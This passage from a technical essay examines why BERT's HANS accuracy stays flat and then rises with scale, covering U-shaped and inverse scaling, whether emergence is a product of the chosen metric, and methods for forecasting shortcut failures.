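A single training run can produce two of these shapes at once. Before fine-tuning, a three-label classifier that guesses evenly is right on 33% of the entailment half and 67% of the non-entailment half. Training on MNLI teaches it the overlap shortcut, which pushes accuracy on the non-entailment half towards zero. If the model later learns to reject some of these pairs, accuracy there rises again.

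On the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap part, BERT-base's accuracy would follow a U shape, starting at 67%, falling to 4% after one epoch and recovering to 44% after six. Accuracy on the entailment pairs follows an upside-down U, from 33% to 97% to 62%. These changes largely cancel out, so overall accuracy is almost flat, going from 50% to 50.5% to 52.8%.

The starting values of 33% and 67% are calculated averages over many random starts, not measurements. HANS pairs resemble one another, so an untrained classifier may well give nearly all of them the same label. A single run could therefore start close to 0% or 100% on the non-entailment half, and only some runs would show the initial fall in the U-shaped curve.

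Bandel and colleagues come closest to testing the early part. They examined some models whose reliance on overlap had not fallen between the first and sixth epochs. Halfway through the first epoch, these models had relied on overlap much more heavily, with similar accuracy on the ordinary development set. This supports their conclusion that the shortcut comes early. But by then a model has seen half its training data, and these cases came from reading comprehension, so they do not show the fall from 67%. At 32 pairs per update, one epoch of MNLI has about 12,000 updates. Scoring both halves of HANS every hundred updates or so, over many seeds, would show whether the fall occurs and how long it takes.

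The main curve could not show the initial fall of a U in any case, because it starts with BERT-tiny, which already scores 64.5% on MNLI. An untrained classifier scores about 33%, and the fall would lie between those two scores.

This U can appear without any ability getting worse. Overall accuracy stays at 50% as the curve falls, because the model only becomes more likely to answer "entailment". A falling score on a test where one answer is always correct can therefore reflect a change in response bias.

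### Tasks on which larger models do worse

McKenzie and colleagues collected examples of inverse scaling through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. They received 99 submissions, tested them on several model families whose training compute ranged over about five orders of magnitude, and gave prizes to 11. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task, so incorrect answer labels don't explain the larger models' failures.

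*Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* proposes four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitate common mistakes in its training data, solve an easier "distractor task" that resembles the real one, or follow a misleading pattern in the solved examples it receives.

One of the winning tasks, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary questions. A model must complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog" or "pigeon". Small models cannot handle the question format and answer at random. Larger ones have learned that a beagle is a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong answer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a still larger model might learn to handle the negation, which would raise accuracy again.

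Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with four sizes of PaLM, the largest trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling, one improved steadily, and these six had a U:

| Task | Possible distractor task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
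| NeQA | Answer as if "not" were absent | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap | Finish a famous quotation in the usual way | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Sig Figs | Round by decimal places instead of significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its outcome instead of its odds | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Resisting Correction | Write the likeliest text instead of copying an error | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
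| Modus Tollens | Repeat a common human error in logic | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |

Only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect end higher than they begin. McKenzie and colleagues make the same objection to three of the other four. Each U-shaped curve is also based on only four models. The smallest was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first step of every curve increases both the amount of training text and the size of the model.

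The distractor explanation is plausible but untested. Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not measure how well the models perform the distractor tasks. Their results give it some indirect support. With one solved example in the prompt, the scaling curves for the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling became flat or U-shaped. On NeQA, adding written reasoning to the example raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.7% to 89.0%. The model could evidently do more of the real task than its original accuracy indicated, much as BERT could after training on a few hundred sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

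The shape also depends on whether the horizontal axis is model size or training time. McKenzie and colleagues tested an Anthropic model family at 15 points during pretraining. On a task about choosing useful new information, accuracy stayed mostly flat over training in the smallest models but fell in the largest. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose, and then fell again near the end of training.

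### Is the overlap shortcut a distractor task?

Checking whether the premise contains every hypothesis word fits much of the description of an abandoned shortcut, since it is easier than judging entailment and often gives the same answer. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS could look U-shaped on its own, but including the entailment half hides the dip in overall accuracy.

Modus Tollens has no such balancing half. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this is why most models score close to either 100% or 0%. A model that changes its preferred answer can go from one extreme to the other without reasoning any better or worse. Adding an equal number of invalid arguments would show whether a model can tell them from valid ones.

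BERT learns the overlap shortcut from MNLI's labels, whereas the contest's models had no special training on NeQA, so their tendency to overlook "not" must come mainly from pretraining. Hindsight Neglect is a closer match to the MNLI case. Its prompt contains ten solved examples in which the outcome of a bet always agrees with its odds, so judging by the outcome gives the correct label every time. The overlap shortcut also gives the correct label for most complete-overlap pairs in MNLI, but about one in ten contradicts it.

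The role of model size also differs. In the distractor explanation, medium-sized models score worse than small ones because they are better at the easy task. But word matching is easy even for BERT-tiny, which accepts nearly all the non-entailed pairs as entailed after one epoch. The predicted U is therefore a pattern over training time, and the BERT family shows little sign of one over model size.

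Wei and colleagues suggest that large models ignore the distractor task. This explanation does not fit BERT well, because switching off the attention heads that link shared words sharply reduced its accuracy on counterexamples. McKenzie and colleagues allow that the easy task may instead be a necessary step in the real one. Word matching could be such a step, because a model has to find "doctor" and "lawyer" in both sentences before it can check which of them visited the other.

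### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above zero at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues give this as one of many examples of emergence. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps often come from the researcher's choice of metric. The same model outputs can show a sudden gain under a discontinuous or non-linear metric and a gradual gain under a continuous or linear one.

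For example, suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. The whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵, so when *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer's group found this gradual improvement in digit accuracy on addition problems, where larger models got more and more of the digits right.

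A HANS answer has only one part, but it still has to pass a cut-off. A model's margin on a pair is its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and its answer is right when the margin is above zero. If the margins on the non-entailment half are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation 1, accuracy on that half is Φ(*μ*). The last row below assumes that accuracy on the entailment half stays at 100%.

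| Average margin, in standard deviations | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the non-entailment half | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 51% | 58% | 75% | 92% |

The margin improves by the same amount at every step, but overall accuracy looks flat and then climbs. Steady improvement could therefore produce a curve much like the one on HANS.

The same assumption lets us convert the main curve into margins. Overall scores of 51%, 54% and 72% for BERT-medium, BERT-base and BERT-large would mean 2%, 8% and 44% on the non-entailment half, or average margins of −2.05, −1.41 and −0.15. The second step is six times as large as the first in overall accuracy but only about twice as large in margin, so the cut-off could account for much of the apparent suddenness. The cut-off also makes the flat part hard to interpret. An overall score of 50.1% corresponds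 to a margin of −2.88, so a difference of less than one point between two small models could hide an improvement of almost one standard deviation.

However, accuracy on the entailment half did not stay at 100% in Bandel and colleagues' runs, and those runs suggest a real change. After six epochs, discrimination (*d*′), which does not depend on the cut-off, was close to zero for the four BERT models from tiny to base but not for BERT-large. If the smaller models had been improving steadily below the cut-off, their *d*′ should have risen too. These values come from accuracies on one part of HANS, and no model tested had between 110 and 340 million parameters, so they cannot show whether the change was abrupt or just fast.

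An experiment to settle this would need probabilities as well as answers:

1. Take many closely spaced checkpoints from one pretraining run and fine-tune each on MNLI in the same way, with many seeds.
2. For every HANS pair, record the log-odds of entailment, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that label.
3. Subtract the average for the non-entailment half from the average for the entailment half, and divide by the typical spread within the halves.
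4. Plot the result against the logarithm of pretraining compute, an axis chosen in advance.

If the value rose steadily while accuracy was flat, the model would have been improving gradually without a gain in accuracy. If the value stayed near zero until accuracy began to rise, then climbed within a small range of compute, that would indicate an abrupt change. Margins on the non-entailment half alone would not be enough, because they also improve when a model becomes more likely to answer non-entailment in general.

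Continuous metrics have given mixed results on other tests. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks the probability of the correct answer improved even among small models whose accuracy was near chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but it did not let Wei and colleagues predict where accuracy would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, even with two continuous metrics, performance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and C-Eval, another exam-style test, still turned upwards once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The paper proposes defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size.

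When HANS accuracy is plotted against perplexity on improbable sentences, a measure close to pretraining loss, it also stays flat through most of the improvement in perplexity and then rises. The debate about other tasks also continues, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Flat accuracy can also result from two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with known jumps in accuracy. They scored each answer as

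score = −(1 − *p*)²

where *p* is the probability of the correct option, rescaled so that the available options add up to 1. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores −1. Under this continuous metric the jump disappeared on a Persian question-answering task, but MMLU and an arithmetic task still rose sharply. The choice of metric therefore explains some jumps better than others.

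Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models. Overall performance began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions stopped falling.

They suggest that distractor tasks may explain the results on the hard questions. For example, one MMLU question asks how heat "doesn't flow" without external energy. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 0.18 to the correct one. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a pattern in which models overfit and do worse on new data as they grow, then improve again at still larger sizes.

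The sorting may create part of this pattern. Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, the same models whose trends they plotted. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options a probability of 0.25, for a score of −0.56 on every question. Somewhat larger models give 0.7 to one option and 0.1 to each of the others, and they tend to agree on which option to favour for reasons unrelated to the right answer. They score −0.09 where that option is correct and −0.81 where it isn't. Sorting by these scores would produce an "easy" group that improves and a "hard" group that gets worse, even though no model has learned anything. This would not explain why the easy group later declines. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would help to separate the effect of sorting from any real difference between the groups.

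HANS avoids this problem because its halves are defined by the correct label, not by how models performed. The two halves still show opposite trends in BERT-base, and these cancel out because a change in response bias raises accuracy on one half and lowers it on the other. Wu and Lo caution that some emergent abilities may not have such opposing trends.

### Jumps between groups of runs

A curve based on one or a few runs per model size can also jump by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of models of different sizes on addition and tested how well they handled longer numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, with few in between. When a single seed was followed across sizes, some seeds gave a smooth curve and others gave a curve that jumped where the seed's run was in the low group at one size and the high group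 at the next.

If a share *π* of the runs belongs to the high group, average accuracy is

average = *π* · high + (1 − *π*) · low

Suppose the low group scores 50% and the high group 75%. As *π* grows from 0 to 1, the average rises smoothly, even though each run scores either 50% or 75%. With only three runs per size, the measured average can only be 50%, 58%, 67% or 75%. When *π* is 0.3, all three runs land in the low group about a third of the time, and the model appears to be on the flat part of the curve.

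It is unclear whether scores on HANS split into two groups across training runs. The 100 BERT-base runs differ widely on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, but a wide spread could also occur within a single group. The runs' weights form two clusters with different average scores, but scores within the larger cluster vary so much that the two clusters' scores may overlap. McCoy and colleagues published the results of each run, so anyone can check whether the scores have one peak or two.

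Those runs cover only one model size, so testing this explanation of the bend would take a similar number of runs at several sizes smaller and larger than BERT-base. If the scores formed two groups that stayed in place, with a growing share of runs in the higher one as size increased, the rise would reflect better odds of a good run. A single group that moved upwards would instead suggest a change in what nearly every run learns.

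## Predicting shortcut failures before they appear

The explanations of the bend so far rely on hindsight, because researchers had already built HANS and trained the larger models. A developer trying to anticipate such a failure lacks one or the other. Without a challenge set, the developer needs to know whether an existing model relies on a shortcut that nobody has tested for. If a challenge set exists but every model fails it, the problem is to predict whether a larger model would do better. MNLI accuracy doesn't help in either case, since models within 1.5 points of each other on MNLI have scored anywhere from 51% to 69% on HANS.

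Several other signals might reveal a shortcut without a challenge set. Some have evidence from HANS behind them, while others are only proposals.

| Signal | What the developer needs | Evidence from HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on counterexamples in the development set | A suspicion about the shortcut | Mixed |
| Score margins on those pairs | The same, plus the model's probabilities | None: a proposal |
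| Training examples that the model learns late | The loss on each example at every epoch | Indirect |
| Loss barriers between seeds | Many fine-tuned copies of one model | Positive for BERT-base, not for RoBERTa |
| Agreement between models | Several models and unlabelled new examples | None, and a calculation suggests it would mislead |
| Accuracy on other out-of-distribution sets | Labels for those sets | No stable pattern |

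### Counterexamples in the development set

The most direct check is the model's accuracy on the few development pairs where the suspected shortcut fails. If there are *n* such pairs and the model gets a share *m* of them right, the 95% interval around *m* extends on each side by about

1.96 · √(*m* · (1 − *m*) / *n*)

The interval is widest when *m* is 50%. The larger published count of counterexamples is 0.19% of pairs, and at that rate the matched development set contains about 18 counterexamples.

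| Counterexamples tested | Where they would come from | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Matched development set, using the smaller published count | ±37 points |
| 18 | Matched development set | ±23 points |
| 37 | Matched and mismatched development sets together | ±16 points |
| 385 | About 208,000 development pairs | ±5 points |
| 727 | The whole training set, through cross-validation | ±4 points |

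An interval of 5 points would thus require a development set about 21 times as large as MNLI's. But a score of zero on 18 pairs would still be strong evidence of a severe failure, because even a model with a true accuracy of 15% would get all 18 wrong only about 5% of the time.

Eighteen pairs might even have shown the climb from BERT-base to BERT-large. If both models were right on every entailment example, their overall HANS scores imply accuracies of 8% for BERT-base and 44% for BERT-large on the non-entailment half. A difference that large on 18 development pairs would be about 2.7 standard errors. The difference between BERT-medium (2%) and BERT-base (8%) would be less than one standard error, so the check could not have shown where the rise began.

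Cross-validation would provide more counterexamples for testing without new data. A developer could split the training set into ten parts, fine-tune ten models on nine parts each, and test each model on the counterexamples in the part left out of its training. This takes ten training runs, and each model trains on about 10% fewer counterexamples.

Another way to get more pairs is to relax the definition. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap levelled off at about the same epoch as its HANS accuracy, so these pairs correctly indicated when to stop training. Accuracy on this wider group can still differ greatly from accuracy on HANS. Joshi and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored 94% on a similar group and 56% on the non-entailment half of HANS.

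All these versions assume the developer already suspects word overlap. A developer who checked 50 possible shortcuts this way, using 95% intervals, should expect two or three false alarms even if the model used none of them.

### Score margins

Unlike accuracy, the model's margins show how close the wrong answers were to being right, because they measure how far each answer fell from the cut-off. The argument that sudden gains come from the choice of metric gives some reason to expect margins to improve before accuracy does.

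With so few pairs, measuring average margins instead of accuracy could help substantially. Under the same assumption about the entailment half, the main curve implies average margins of −2.05 standard deviations for BERT-medium and −1.41 for BERT-base. With 18 pairs, each average has a standard error of 0.24, so the difference of 0.64 is about 1.9 times its standard error. The difference in accuracy is only about 0.8 times its standard error.

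To allow for response bias, the developer could compare these margins with those on entailment pairs that have complete overlap. The matched development set should contain about 54 such pairs. This comparison would show whether the model separates the two kinds of pair better, but only for the natural sentences in MNLI, and any improvement might not carry over to HANS.

### Late-learned examples and differences between seeds

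A developer with no particular shortcut in mind could look at the training examples that the model learns last. For BERT-base, these included MNLI's high-overlap counterexamples.

But many other examples are hard too. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs all failed on the same 526 development pairs. Even if all 18 expected counterexamples were among them, they would make up only about 3%. The rest would include mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, and someone would still have to notice that a few of the 526 shared the feature of complete overlap. The automatic search in *Peel, Don't Whack* also examined a model's mistakes, but it missed the overlap shortcut.

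Comparing models trained with different seeds can also help predict shortcut failures, without guessing what the shortcut is. Juneja and colleagues clustered BERT models by the loss barriers between them. These clusters predicted accuracy on the lexical overlap cases in HANS much better than sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises around a single model. Barriers in the training loss also worked, so the method doesn't need a development set.

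However, the clusters don't show which models are better. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models formed a cluster by itself and had the best out-of-distribution score, 0.576 compared with an average of 0.537 for the others. On MNLI, models in the small cluster did worse on lexical overlap but tended to do better on constituents, so the choice between clusters depends on which errors matter.

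The method also takes a lot of computing time. Comparing all pairs of 100 models took 114 hours on graphics processors. A more basic limit is that there might be no clusters to find if every run had learned the same shortcut equally well. RoBERTa formed no clear clusters, but it also handled lexical overlap better, so the absence of clusters is not in itself a warning sign.

### Agreement between models

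Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, propose a way to estimate out-of-distribution accuracy without any labels for the new data. They use agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. Across more than 20 benchmarks, they found that when out-of-distribution accuracy follows a straight line on probit axes, agreement between neural networks follows nearly the same line. The basic method has three steps:

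1. Measure how often pairs of models agree on in-distribution examples and on unlabelled out-of-distribution examples.
2. Fit a line to these agreement values on probit axes.
3. Use that line to convert each model's known in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its out-of-distribution accuracy.

Where agreement followed a line, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. On a reproduction of CIFAR-10, the slopes were 0.842 for accuracy and 0.857 for agreement. On the tissue-image dataset Camelyon17, neither followed a line, with an *R*² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A developer can therefore take a poor agreement fit as a sign that the estimates are unreliable. The evidence comes almost entirely from images, though Baek and colleagues also examined a reading-comprehension test.

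This method would fail if the models shared a shortcut, because models that follow the same rule agree even when they are wrong. In Bandel and colleagues' results after one epoch, for example, BERT-tiny scored 64.0% on MNLI and BERT-base scored 83.8%, so the two models agreed on at most 80.2% of the pairs. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, BERT-tiny answered entailment for about 99.9% of pairs and BERT-base for 96.9%, so they agreed on at least 96.7%.

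Agreement rises by more than 16 points from MNLI to HANS, while the accuracy of both models falls to about 50%. Anyone who used agreement to judge difficulty would conclude that HANS was the easier test. These figures are medians over several runs, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

The same calculation suggests that agreement can also be a warning sign. If models that often disagree on ordinary data suddenly agree on almost everything in a new set, they may share a shortcut. The new set may also just be easy, so the developer would have to label a few examples to tell which. To notice the problem with overlap at all, the developer would need unlabelled pairs with complete overlap, which are rare in naturally collected data.

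### Results on other out-of-distribution sets

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one challenge set also does well on others. They used seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tested it repeatedly during training on seven other sets, including HANS. They removed neutral examples, so chance accuracy was 50% on every set.

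Scores on two sets can rise together just because the model is getting better at NLI. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve *f*_d for each test set *d* that predicts accuracy on it from in-distribution accuracy. For a checkpoint *t*, the residual is

*e*_d(*t*) = accuracy on *d* − *f*_d(in-distribution accuracy)

If the curves predict 55% on HANS and 52% on ANLI, a checkpoint that scores 58% and 50% has residuals of +3 and −2 points. The partial correlation between two sets is the correlation between their residuals across all checkpoints. A positive value means checkpoints that score higher than predicted on one set tend to do so on the other.

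The partial correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. The same two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and neither training set gave clearer results.

The plain accuracies also show that accuracy on one set can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. The table gives averages over three runs of the largest model in each family, trained on 128 MNLI examples. SciTail is an NLI set based on science exam questions.

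| Model | MNLI | HANS | ANLI | PAWS | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 89.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 48.6% | 74.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 87.4% | 61.5% | 68.3% | 66.9% | 53.7% |

OLMo2 and OPT are about two points apart on both MNLI and HANS, but OLMo2 is 15 points better on ANLI and 18 points better on PAWS, while OPT is 21 points better on SciTail. HANS accuracy would not have predicted any of these differences.

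Noise may explain some of the inconsistency in the partial correlations. All seven models trained on 128 MNLI examples had average HANS accuracy between 51% and 62%, which leaves little real variation to correlate with anything else. Neighbouring checkpoints in one run also have similar weights, so they aren't independent observations. The study is good evidence against relying on a single challenge set, but weaker evidence that no stable relationships exist, especially among fully fine-tuned models like those on the main curve.

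Even within HANS, accuracy on different types of cases need not rise and fall together. In Juneja and colleagues' analysis of the BERT runs, higher MNLI accuracy was associated with higher accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases but lower accuracy on the non-entailed constituent cases.

### Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy

Among those BERT runs, the usual practice of keeping the model or checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy would therefore tend to favour models that are better on lexical overlap cases and worse on constituent cases.

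In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show that selecting models by in-distribution accuracy can also lead to choosing ones that are worse overall on new data. They retrained only the last layer of ten image networks that had been trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, using ten new seeds for each network and between one and ten epochs. For nearly all the networks, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on slides from a hospital not in the training data.

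The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained a more varied set of models. They trained 24 copies of the last layer together and added a penalty when two copies responded to the same features. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the outputs of two copies and *h* is their shared input, the penalty adds up

∇_h *g*ᵢ · ∇_h *g*ⱼ

over all pairs of copies and all training images. Each gradient ∇_h shows which changes in the input would most affect that copy's answer, so the penalty pushes the copies to depend on different features. The new models covered a wider range of accuracies and made the downward trend much clearer.

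The trend is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten epochs and combined all ten networks, the points formed a vertical line because in-distribution accuracy was similar while out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. They argue that earlier studies overlooked such trade-offs by testing too narrow a range of models. They found inverse relationships of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On two of these, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was a poor choice for new data.

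Such a trade-off can arise when a feature helps on one dataset and misleads on another. If cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures but on sand in the test pictures, a model that relies more on the background will improve on the first set and get worse on the second. Overlap, by contrast, predicts the correct label on half of HANS, so a model that relies on it more need not fall below 50% overall.

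Teney and colleagues cite the variation between BERT seeds on HANS as a related case, but it mostly resembles the vertical line. MNLI accuracy is a reasonable guide to HANS accuracy when the differences between models are large. BERT-large, for example, beats BERT-base on both. MNLI accuracy is least useful for choosing among seeds, epochs and training programs, because the scores are nearly equal. A small labelled sample can be more useful for those choices. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS pairs were enough to identify a good checkpoint.

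### Forecasting rare failures of one model

Some forecasting methods extrapolate from failures that have not yet happened. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the fact that a model used billions of times may do things that never occurred in a test of a few hundred questions. For each test question, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it yet. They convert this into a score,

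*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and assume that among the highest-scoring questions, the logarithm of the share with a score above *ψ* falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst case among many more questions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

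Jones and colleagues' method would not have predicted the bend in HANS accuracy, because it forecasts how the same model will behave on more questions, not how a larger model will behave on the same questions. It also assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in distribution to future work. BERT's failure on HANS was also not rare in their sense. The development set already contained about 18 pairs of the kind BERT usually got wrong, so testing more MNLI pairs would not have exposed the failure unless they were sorted by kind first.

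### Forecasting the next model

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address the second problem, in which every current model is at chance and the developer wants to know when a stronger one will improve. They observed that fine-tuning on a task makes accuracy start rising in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. They describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls below a point *E*, then rising in a straight line:

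accuracy = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The point *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*,

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*

They fit this to weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then reduce *D* to the handful of examples in a prompt to forecast when prompted models' accuracy will start to rise.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters to forecast results for models with 7 and 13 billion. All four main forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of pretraining loss) of the true point. The researchers then withheld the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

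| Task | Further training compute needed to reach the rise |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

They also forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a difficult programming test at about 325 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check this.

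The differences in model size on the HANS curve fall partly within this range. BERT-base has 2.6 times as many parameters as BERT-medium, and BERT-large has about 8 times as many as BERT-medium. If all the models had seen the same amount of text, a forecast from BERT-medium might have extended to the bend in the curve, but not as far as BERT-large.

The method would need some changes. Fine-tuning on HANS itself would not help if models quickly reach 100%, because even weak models would then be past the point where accuracy starts to rise. A developer could instead add different numbers of counterexamples to MNLI, such as Min and colleagues' sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and find the pretraining loss at which HANS accuracy starts to rise for each number. Extrapolating back to the number of counterexamples already in MNLI would predict where the rise starts with ordinary training.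 The developer would have to suspect the overlap shortcut first, and Snell and colleagues did not test anything like this.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. It summarises each model's abilities in a few numbers and assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. The paper reports that several emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and are predictable from smaller models. It also reports that simpler benchmarks can precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

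A sigmoid is difficult to fit when all the available models are on its flat part. Suppose HANS accuracy rises from 50% to 100% as MNLI accuracy *x* increases:

HANS accuracy = 50 + 50 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − *x*₀) / *w*))

Here *x*₀ is the midpoint of the rise and *w* is its width. A curve with *x*₀ = 83.5 and *w* = 1 and a curve with *x*₀ = 91.3 and *w* = 3 both pass within about one point of all four BERT models from tiny to medium. For BERT-large, the first curve predicts 96% and the second 57%, while the true score was 72%. The four small models are therefore almost no help in predicting BERT-large's score. Ruan and colleagues' measures of ability might work better than MNLI accuracy as the horizontal axis, but they would have to vary with HANS accuracy among models that still score close to 50%.

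Fine-tuning also limits how well shortcut failures can be predicted. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base with two training programs and got average HANS scores of 54% and 69%. A forecast based only on the pretrained model would have to give both the same score.
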